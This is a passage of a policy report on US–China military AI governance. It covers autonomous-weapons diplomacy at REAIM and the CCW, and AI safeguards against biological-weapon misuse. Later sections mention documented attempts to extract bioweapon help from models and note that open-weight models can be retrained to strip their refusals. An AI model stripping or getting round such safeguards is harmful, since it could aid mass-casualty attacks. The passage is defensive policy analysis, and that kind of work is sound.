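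Congress may write some of the safeguards into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would codify the directive's review process, require ways to intervene in or terminate an operation, and create a register of failures and near misses. It would also prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a firmer rule than existing law. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would have to check whether the weapons work faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

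The Pentagon has resisted limits set by its suppliers. The Arms Control Association reports that it adopted a policy requiring AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026, it took coercive action against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In his June memorandum, Trump then told agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. The Pentagon clearly wants to set the limits itself, though this doesn't prove that it wants fewer of them overall.

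The Pentagon is also reorganising to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo dated 30 November that sets out the timetable, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command begin operating by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

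According to the memo, the command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Its weapons would still have to go through the directive's reviews unless the rewrite changes those reviews. But the reviews require three senior signatures, twice, for each new or substantially modified weapon, and they may come under pressure if the command succeeds in buying and adapting drones quickly.

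The declaration seems to be dormant, though the Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn from it. The June memorandum rescinded a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security but did not mention the declaration. There is no sign of recent activity, and CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to work "previously done" under the declaration to help other armed forces. A political declaration has no exit procedure, so a government can leave one simply by ceasing to take part.

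### The summit in A Coruña

The Hague summit was the first in a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the United States declined to endorse "Pathways to Action", a text that resembled its own declaration. It contained 20 non-binding principles on matters such as testing, training and human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. States would share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security".

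Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, said that 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) put the number at 40 and compared the three summits.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
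| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 | No | No |

Most of the published reasons come from observers, not the two governments. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not.

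Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates China's official account of the summit, which does not explain why China declined to join the declaration. The Chinese delegate called for weapons to "always" remain under human control and for the UN to play its role. He also said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces but would not enter an arms race.

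According to Geopolitechs, Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, argued that Washington refused because it wants to protect its lead and does not want to write rules jointly with China. He said Beijing refused because it finds "responsible use" too vague and fears that the framework would entrench Western dominance. He added that China is catching up and needs room to develop its own military AI.

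Jin's account of American motives deserves some caution because it comes from a rival's press. He also writes as if the United States had rejected binding rules, when nothing in the document was binding. His account of China is more informative, because he acknowledges that a country trying to catch up has a reason to avoid limits. That fits with China wanting to stay free to build controllable weapons, which its definition of a banned weapon also allows.

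The document's contents can explain only part of the US refusal. US armed forces already had policies on testing, training and human responsibility, so the principles would have required little change. The Trump administration may have objected to international commitments in general, as it had in the UN vote on military AI three months earlier. If so, the refusal is weak evidence of how much testing or human control the administration wants in its own forces.

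### A workable norm or a substitute for a treaty

Supporters of the American declaration see it as a set of rules that armed forces already using AI could follow. CNAS called it a blueprint for a growing consensus and expected it to make military AI safer. Its breadth is an advantage. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover software that only recommends targets to an officer, but the declaration's measures on testing and automation bias apply to it. The working groups could also help smaller armed forces learn to review and test what they buy.

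Campaigners for a treaty see the declaration as an attempt to make these weapons respectable. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* reports that an official of Stop Killer Robots called the February text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused the United States of trying to undermine efforts towards a treaty. The note itself is milder but supports part of the criticism. It finds that the American approach aims to facilitate military AI, and that its non-binding form implies that existing law is adequate. A government that accepts this has little reason to negotiate a new treaty. Steene and Jenks quote one of the declaration's stated goals, which is to preserve states' ability to "responsibly develop and use AI in the military domain".

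If the declaration was meant to head off a treaty, it has not worked so far. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed treaty negotiations in 2018, yet Austria later endorsed the declaration and agreed to chair a working group. The declaration is "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere, and the parties to the CCW decided in November 2026 to draw up an instrument. The declaration may still have given governments that dislike a treaty something else to support.

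There is equally little evidence that the declaration works as a norm. For the United States, it was a shallow agreement in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because it repeated what the Pentagon already required. It could be deeper for a country that had no procedures for testing or reviewing military AI. To show this, researchers would need to find a military that changed or delayed a weapon because of the declaration, and no such case seems to be public.

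The US declaration sets out good practice for nearly all military AI but has no legal force, whereas China proposes a binding ban on a class of weapons so small that it may be empty. The Chinese ban would not cover a drone swarm that learns but has an abort command. Under the US declaration, a state should test such a swarm and monitor what it learns, but the declaration would give other states no legal claim if the state did neither. A binding rule as broad as the declaration would constrain both countries' armed forces, and neither government has proposed one.

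## What the powers accepted and refused in the 2025 and 2026 autonomous weapons talks

Between November 2025 and November 2026, many governments pressed the major powers to agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, first in votes in New York and then in Geneva. The United States and Russia resisted throughout. China did not openly oppose the idea but did little to support it.

### Two votes in New York

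The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted twice on how the parties to the CCW should proceed.

| Vote | Request to the CCW's parties | In favour | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Finish the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| 29 October 2026 | "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | Against | Against | Not against |

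The first resolution, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed, mentioned negotiation only as a future step. Although the second asked for negotiations to begin, it received seven more votes than the first. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined the United States and Russia in opposing it, and nine states abstained. China was not among the five opponents, so it supported the resolution, abstained or did not vote.

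Neither resolution required a treaty, because an "instrument" can also be a set of voluntary guidelines. So the United States and Russia rejected a call for negotiations even though the result might not have bound them. Løvold reports that both preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

China's abstention in 2025 is harder to explain. That October, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs had repeated that China would support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". A vote for "future negotiation" would have been consistent with this position and committed China to nothing. China may have thought that even mentioning future negotiation was premature, or it may not have wanted the Assembly to direct the work of the CCW, because it has a veto only in the CCW. A few weeks later, in a working paper, China asked only that the expert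 group continue its discussions "in accordance with its mandate".

### The experts' draft and its last day

From 2024 the expert group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This covers far more than China's five-part definition, because it also includes weapons with an off switch. But the group's agreement on this description was provisional until it agreed on the whole text.

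Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that had called the text a good enough basis for negotiations by 4 September 2026. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. But they endorsed versions from before the group's final session, and the text it adopted was weaker.

The chair made some of the cuts himself. On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, he circulated a revised draft without one much-disputed paragraph. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, records his explanation that some governments rejected the paragraph's "shall" as treaty language, but that replacing it with "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion.

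Most delegations that spoke that day could accept the new draft. South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept it as it stood. Switzerland called it a minimum, and Brazil said that further dilution would be "untenable". Russia welcomed the draft as a step towards consensus but wanted more "fine-tuning". The American delegate thought it was a good enough basis for further work. He said the remaining task was a technical one, to make sure the text stated the law accurately for governments that had joined different treaties.

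On Friday, the United States and Russia forced the removal of key safeguards, according to a Washington Post report of 26 September cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan (2026) gives more of the Post's account in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The two delegations struck out requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that states consider ethics when using them, and that people review the targets an AI system picks before an attack. They did this in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

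Public statements confirm much of this. On Thursday, Armenia praised the draft's safeguards on reliability. A week later, at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, Brazil complained that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, as every earlier version had, according to a United Nations transcript. It also said the group had failed to recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental last-minute changes but did not name them. The claim that these were the United States and Russia rests on the Post's three unnamed sources and the documents it saw.

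According to a United Nations transcript, the chair proposed that the delegates "stop the clock", an old diplomatic device, and reconvene at 7.30 that evening to finish. They adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, although it is officially dated the 4th.

The report kept the description of an autonomous weapon, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability. Governments disagreed about how much else it kept. France told the preparatory meeting that the report still separated weapons to prohibit from weapons to regulate, while Cuba regretted the loss of that approach. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but thought it left room for more in November.

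As Tan notes, the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons contains several provisions similar to those American diplomats struck out, so the deletions do not show that Washington wants unreliable weapons. The diplomats seem to have objected to having an international text set the standard. The objection has some legal basis, because lawyers may later cite a text that states adopted by consensus as evidence of what the law requires, but France and Portugal had both pointed out on Thursday that the draft was not a treaty. The Pentagon was also rewriting its directive, and may not have wanted to endorse the old requirements abroad just before changing them at home.

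### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with an ambitious proposal from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons. He had suggested 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted the draft by 2027.

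Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority still supported Schialer's plan early in the week. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text from draft to draft. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, so his judgements are partisan, but his account of the final wording matches other reports.

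| Time | Proposed task | Proposed result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", both still in dispute | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", with further rules "where appropriate" |
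| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday 21 November, about 2.00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

The supporters of a treaty first gave up their demand for a protocol. By two in the morning, they were asking only for a mandate to negotiate something that would include prohibitions. Russia still refused, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, both terms had been removed.

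Under the final mandate, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. The parties will have to agree on that by consensus too.

The change of verb may matter less than the loss of the protocol, because UN bodies also "elaborate" treaties. The committee that wrote the UN convention on cybercrime, which began as a Russian initiative, had a mandate to "elaborate" a convention, so governments knew from the start that they were writing binding law.

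### What each power wanted

The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, the Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate had already asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions each year. He suggested subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law. He said the exchanges would inform "the elaboration of an instrument", a form of "elaborate", the verb that later replaced "negotiate". The United States kept the legal form open, as it wanted, but got two years instead of five.

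These requests would have produced serious work on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. They would also have postponed any decision into the 2030s, by which time armies would have bought and used many more of these weapons. The American policy may have come from a wish to get the law right, a wish to keep building, or both.

Russia wanted less than this. In September its delegate said that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions" and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control of its weapons. He also saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons, including for compliance with humanitarian law. The refusal of "prohibitions and restrictions" in November was striking because the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Russia's chief delegate reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations"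 of any kind. Other delegates suspected a "two-level game", in which a negotiator points to constraints at home to win concessions abroad, and if they were right, the tactic succeeded.

China has left the shortest record of any of the powers. In a statement of only a few sentences to the September meeting, it welcomed the experts' report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, and hoped that "consensus-based negotiations" on the mandate would produce an acceptable one. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and several others asked for talks on a treaty at the same meeting, but China did not.

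China also seems to have said little in the expert group. It is not among the 25 countries that Automated Decision Research lists as speaking at least five times in the March 2026 session, with Russia first and the United States fourth. (The organisation gives a total of 26, so its list may be missing a country.) Løvold's account of the final night in November does not mention China.

Outside Geneva, Chinese officials kept repeating the principle of human control. In March a defence ministry spokesman said people must control all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so he could easily draw a contrast. American officials reported the unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military AI in the same week as the Review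 Conference.

China's statements fit a government that would one day accept a treaty on its own terms but will not make a diplomatic effort to get one by 2028. They do not show what China would have done if Russia had yielded.

### A step forward or two more years of talk

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" and argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, in which the parties told the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument". Now they want the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more guarded. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, she speaks of a "significant achievement" but also of a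 glass half full or half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Some campaigners have given up on the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold reached the same conclusion.

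As critics say, the mandate guarantees nothing, and the United States or Russia can block a protocol in 2028 just as they blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026. But moving the talks elsewhere also has drawbacks. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned in September that parallel forums would deepen divisions. Singapore, which was more cautious about a treaty, said that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". A treaty that left out Russia and the United States could still influence their allies and suppliers.

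### Supporting a text that someone else will block

A government's support for a treaty is weak evidence of its preferences if it expects another government to block the treaty. A small calculation shows how weak. Suppose that a government would lose c if the parties adopted a binding protocol. It gains r in reputation by supporting the protocol and would pay k in blame for blocking it. If v is the probability that someone else will block it, support is worth r − (1 − v)c and blocking is worth −k. The government does at least as well by supporting the protocol if

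v ≥ 1 − (r + k)/c.

If c is 10 and r and k are each 1, the government can safely support a protocol it dislikes once it is 80 per cent sure that another state will veto it. The United States and Russia had publicly opposed negotiations, so a government could easily have been that confident in November 2026. No state has to join a protocol, so c includes only the pressure to join and the embarrassment of staying out. A smaller c makes insincere support safer.

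The 163 votes in New York therefore do not show that 163 governments are ready to accept limits on their own weapons. Support appears to shrink as the commitment becomes more specific, to 98 states in Geneva and 76 that endorsed the experts' draft. The counts are not directly comparable, though, because only 128 states belong to the CCW and some had not stated a position.

One country's veto can also conceal whether others would have objected. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but he attributes the last objections, made after two in the morning, to Russia alone. By then the text required consensus and left the legal form open. The United States might have accepted it, or might have blocked it if Russia had not done so first. Its vote against negotiations three weeks earlier suggests it would have blocked the text, but Russia's refusal meant it did not have to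 decide.

China abstained on the 2025 resolution, even though a yes vote would have bound it to nothing and helped its reputation while the United States and Russia were voting no. This suggests that China cares about more than its reputation and really does want to control the timing of negotiations, though the abstention is weak evidence of which weapons it would eventually agree to ban.

Russia provides the clearest evidence because it took the blame for refusing the word "negotiate". It could have accepted "negotiate, by consensus" and still vetoed any protocol two years later, so refusing gave it no extra legal protection. It apparently wanted to prevent even the expectation of a treaty from forming. In the two-state model, this looks most like a deadlock, in which a state prefers competition to mutual restraint. A government that wanted mutual limits but expected its rivals to cheat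 might also have refused, but it would have had reason to talk about verification. Russia argued instead that existing law was enough.

Negotiations outside the CCW would test the commitment of the treaty's supporters better than another resolution. They could no longer rely on Russia or the United States to veto a treaty, so each would have to decide whether to help write rules that could be adopted, and then whether to sign.

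## Keeping AI from helping to make biological weapons

Governments fear that a terrorist or criminal group will use AI to help make a biological weapon, whereas with autonomous weapons each government mainly fears its rival's army. A disease released in one country can spread to its rival, so both are safer when either one keeps AI from helping such a group. Neither has to give up a weapon it admits to wanting, because both have joined the treaty that bans biological weapons. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024) made this case before the first official talks on AI, and proposed starting with tools that neither government wants terrorists to have.

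A government can have companies make their public models refuse dangerous requests while letting its own laboratories use an unrestricted version for vaccine research or defence.

Private experts in both countries have endorsed this common interest. In their *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called for making the prevention of misuse of bioscience by non-state actors "a shared priority". They also wanted joint international assessments of the risks where AI and the life sciences overlap.

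Some users have already tried to get AI to help with biological weapons. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support the development of a biological weapon. Google reported one user who tried to produce a development guide. Both companies described attempts to get information from a model, which is far from having a working weapon.

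### Why one country's safeguards are not enough

A group that wants help making a biological weapon can use any AI model that provides it. A government's safeguards therefore protect it only if the other country's models also refuse or are too weak to help much. The two-state model used so far omits this because it treats a state's risk as independent of what its rival does.

Suppose that one state leads in AI and another follows. If groups trying to make biological weapons can use the leader's best model, each state's expected harm is 10 points. If they can use only the follower's weaker model, it is 6 points. Safeguards stop a model from helping these groups, but a state that imposes them loses k points through lost sales, refused requests from honest biologists and limits on releasing models. These numbers are hypothetical.

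| Who has safeguards | Payoffs if k = 1 | Payoffs if k = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −1 each | −7 each |
| Only the leader | Leader −7, follower −6 | Leader −13, follower −6 |
| Only the follower | Leader −10, follower −11 | Leader −10, follower −17 |
| Neither | −10 each | −10 each |

If k is 1, the leader does better with safeguards whatever the follower does. The follower then wants safeguards too, since a payoff of −1 is better than −6. The two states reach the best outcome without a treaty or inspectors.

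If k is 7, the follower does better without safeguards whatever the leader does. The leader would then give up 7 points to reduce its harm by 4, so it drops its safeguards too. Both states end up with −10, although each would get −7 if both had safeguards. A shared fear of terrorists may therefore fail to produce cooperation once safeguards become burdensome.

The size of the lead matters too. If the follower's model were just as capable, the leader's safeguards would achieve nothing by themselves, and the issue would become an assurance game even with k at 1.

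### A treaty without inspectors

The main international rule is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Its parties, which include almost every state, promise never to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine.

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prevent banned activity on its territory, including by private groups. A government could reasonably read this as a duty to stop companies from providing AI that helps people make biological weapons. But the convention does not mention AI, and it lets each state choose its own measures.

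The convention also has no system for checking compliance. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls it in essence "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". The Soviet Union, which helped draft the convention, secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

In the 1990s the parties negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would do little to detect cheating and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will fail to agree in such a case.

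Verification is hard, whatever one thinks of the American decision, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly believe true verification may be impossible. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that earlier efforts even considered restricting breweries. He also mentions that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan because satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons.

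### Trump's proposal for verification by AI

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that ...". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also called on every nation to stop developing biological weapons. According to NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025), he said he would meet other leaders about the project.

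The speech seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Fluegel writes that Russia called the idea "brilliant", but this is little indication of whether it would admit inspectors, because there was no text to accept. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) noted that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and found little substance in what he said.

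Fluegel suggests that AI could support the convention by scanning public information for signs of secret programmes and helping poorer countries with their voluntary reports. But the experts he describes, including those enthusiastic about AI, do not think it could close the verification gap by itself.

A system "that everyone can trust" would be difficult to build for political reasons too. It would need data on laboratories, purchases and research in many countries. If American companies supplied the software, China could fear that the American government would learn about the Chinese biotechnology industry, or that the system would judge some countries more harshly than others. Software that might catch more cheats could also expose more secrets. Fluegel recommends appealing to Trump's wish to export American AI, which might keep the White House interested but would do little to reassure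 China.

By December 2025 Fluegel had seen no further action from the administration, and the administration does not appear to have published a design since then. Meanwhile, the parties have continued with a working group they set up before the speech, whose seven subjects include compliance and verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the group's August 2026 session, where delegates made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but disagreed sharply about how far states may restrict transfers of biological materials and technology. They had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

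Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must address the full range of biological threats, including those to agriculture and materiel and those that AI makes possible. That may be right, but a wider agenda would give governments more to disagree about.

### What each government has done at home

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about speeding up American AI, but its biosecurity section calls for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check their customers. The government would enforce this rule instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances. Suppliers would also share information about suspicious customers.

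For AI models, the plan relies on testing. It assigns the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most advanced systems for national security risks, including biological ones. The plan sets no legal limit on how much help a model may give.

The administration was slower to carry out its plans for screening. An executive order of May 2025 required the White House science office to revise or replace the existing screening framework within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline. A year later, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, still saw "critical gaps" in how the United States handles the biological risks of general-purpose models, and devoted an appendix to legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

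In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the administration considered going further and requiring a government review of new models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority*. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that by September Trump was saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He evidently sees safeguards as a disadvantage in the contest with China.

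China's best-known contribution on biosecurity is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for codes of conduct in biological research. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a network of science academies finished them in 2021. The guidelines are voluntary and older than today's AI models, but American and Chinese institutions wrote them together when relations between their governments were poor.

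China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in 2024, deals with the models themselves. The second version, from September 2025, warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advises developers to exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training. Like the American plan, the framework is a statement of policy and does not create penalties.

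China's November 2025 white paper on arms control also backed a stronger BWC with binding verification, as China has for many years. China risks little by supporting this as long as the United States opposes a protocol, just as a government risks little by supporting a ban on autonomous weapons that Russia will block. Lewis says that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own, which is another reason for caution. A serious American offer on verification would be a better test of what China wants.

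### Whether the US–China dialogue covers biology

Neither China nor the United States named biological misuse when they announced an AI dialogue in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the subject as "risks and benefits related to AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House used almost the same words. The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Berkowitz found it unclear what would count as one.

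Talks between the US and China could still cover biological weapons as part of a broader subject, the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the discussions said, ahead of the Beijing summit in May, that the talks might cover misuse by non-state actors with powerful open-source tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

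By September the American side was stressing a different kind of misuse, cyberattacks directed by AI. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reported that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring these attacks and had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. In November Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Developers commonly test for biological risks, so the exchange could include those tests, but the published accounts do not confirm that it has.

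Chinese scholars have been more explicit. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, calls biological misuse and AI-enabled cyber risks "logical starting points" for the dialogue. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, named biosecurity among the areas where AI could give non-state actors new means of attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In the same collection, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University includes cyberattacks and fraud, but not biology, in her list of high-risk issues that the talks should cover. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to treat open-source models as a security problem.

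R. David Edelman, an American who has spent seven years in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, thinks the United States and China share an anxiety about AI and national security. His interview in Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) covers both biological and cyber risks. Agreement in such talks is only modest evidence of what the two governments want, because people who favour cooperation are more likely to take part.

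### Open models and the cost of strict rules

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests, watch for suspicious accounts and fix safeguards that fail. Anthropic, for example, tried to judge users' intent from the subject of their questions and from signs such as a hidden identity or location. NTI reports that the company's model still gave one user information because the research also had a plausible legitimate purpose. Anthropic found the case afterwards, but if the user had been running the model at home, nobody would have been monitoring its use.

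Some companies release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. A skilled user can then retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot take back the copies. For these models, China's advice to keep dangerous material out of the training data might work better than refusals, since removing refusals does not give a model knowledge it never learned. But a user could supply the missing documents, and a model with gaps in its knowledge of biology may be less useful to medical researchers.

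Both governments nevertheless want open models to succeed. The AI Action Plan encourages American companies to release them, partly in the hope that the rest of the world will build on American technology. Chinese companies rely heavily on open release to win users abroad, and their best models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

A strict rule against releasing the weights of any model that could help with biological weapons would therefore restrict Chinese companies much more than Anthropic or OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, and it would raise the follower's k. Beijing would also have reason to suspect the motive, because the rule would both hinder terrorists and remove free competitors to American products. Bessent gave it more reason in May, when he said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" in the same interview in which he announced the protocol.

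Americans have the opposite suspicion. Lewis thinks China may be tempted to negotiate if it believes talks could hamper American progress. He also wrote in August that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously. The September agreement to hold a dialogue weakens that claim, although a dialogue commits China to very little.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes avoiding the conflict by discussing weapons-related misuse but not open-source policy or export controls. This would make the talks easier to hold, but it would also exclude the decision that matters most for misuse, which is whether to release a capable model at all.

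Governments could instead agree to test models before release and withhold only those above a certain level of biological danger. At first this would affect few models, so k would stay low. But models that are better at biology in general may also be more dangerous, so in time the rule could cover most of the models companies want to release.

Screening DNA orders interferes much less with the competition over AI. It can stop a dangerous order whatever model the customer used, and AI companies lose nothing by it. Here too, protection is only as strong as the weakest supplier, since a customer refused by suppliers in one country can try those in another. Matching rules would therefore help both countries, and DNA makers and their customers would bear most of the cost.

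### Suspicion about state programmes

Safeguards against terrorists do not limit what a government does in its own laboratories, and the major powers distrust one another about biological weapons. In its yearly compliance reports, the US State Department has accused Russia of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme and has raised concerns about Chinese research with possible military uses. Russia has accused the United States of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, a claim that Fluegel describes as disinformation.

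Competition in AI could deepen this distrust. In NTI's September article, Nathan Paxton argues that China might change its view of American intentions on biological weapons if the United States pursued AI superiority without adequate safeguards. He draws on Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst of a rival and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. Paxton bases his warning on theory and does not claim that Beijing's view has already changed.

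Lewis considers biological weapons easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He doubts that AI changes this. If he is right, a state has little to gain from building them, and n remains high for governments. The argument is less reassuring about a group that does not care whether its members survive. Lewis also understates the record when he says that nobody has used such weapons except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan attacked Chinese towns with them in the Second World War, and someone mailed anthrax to American offices in 2001.

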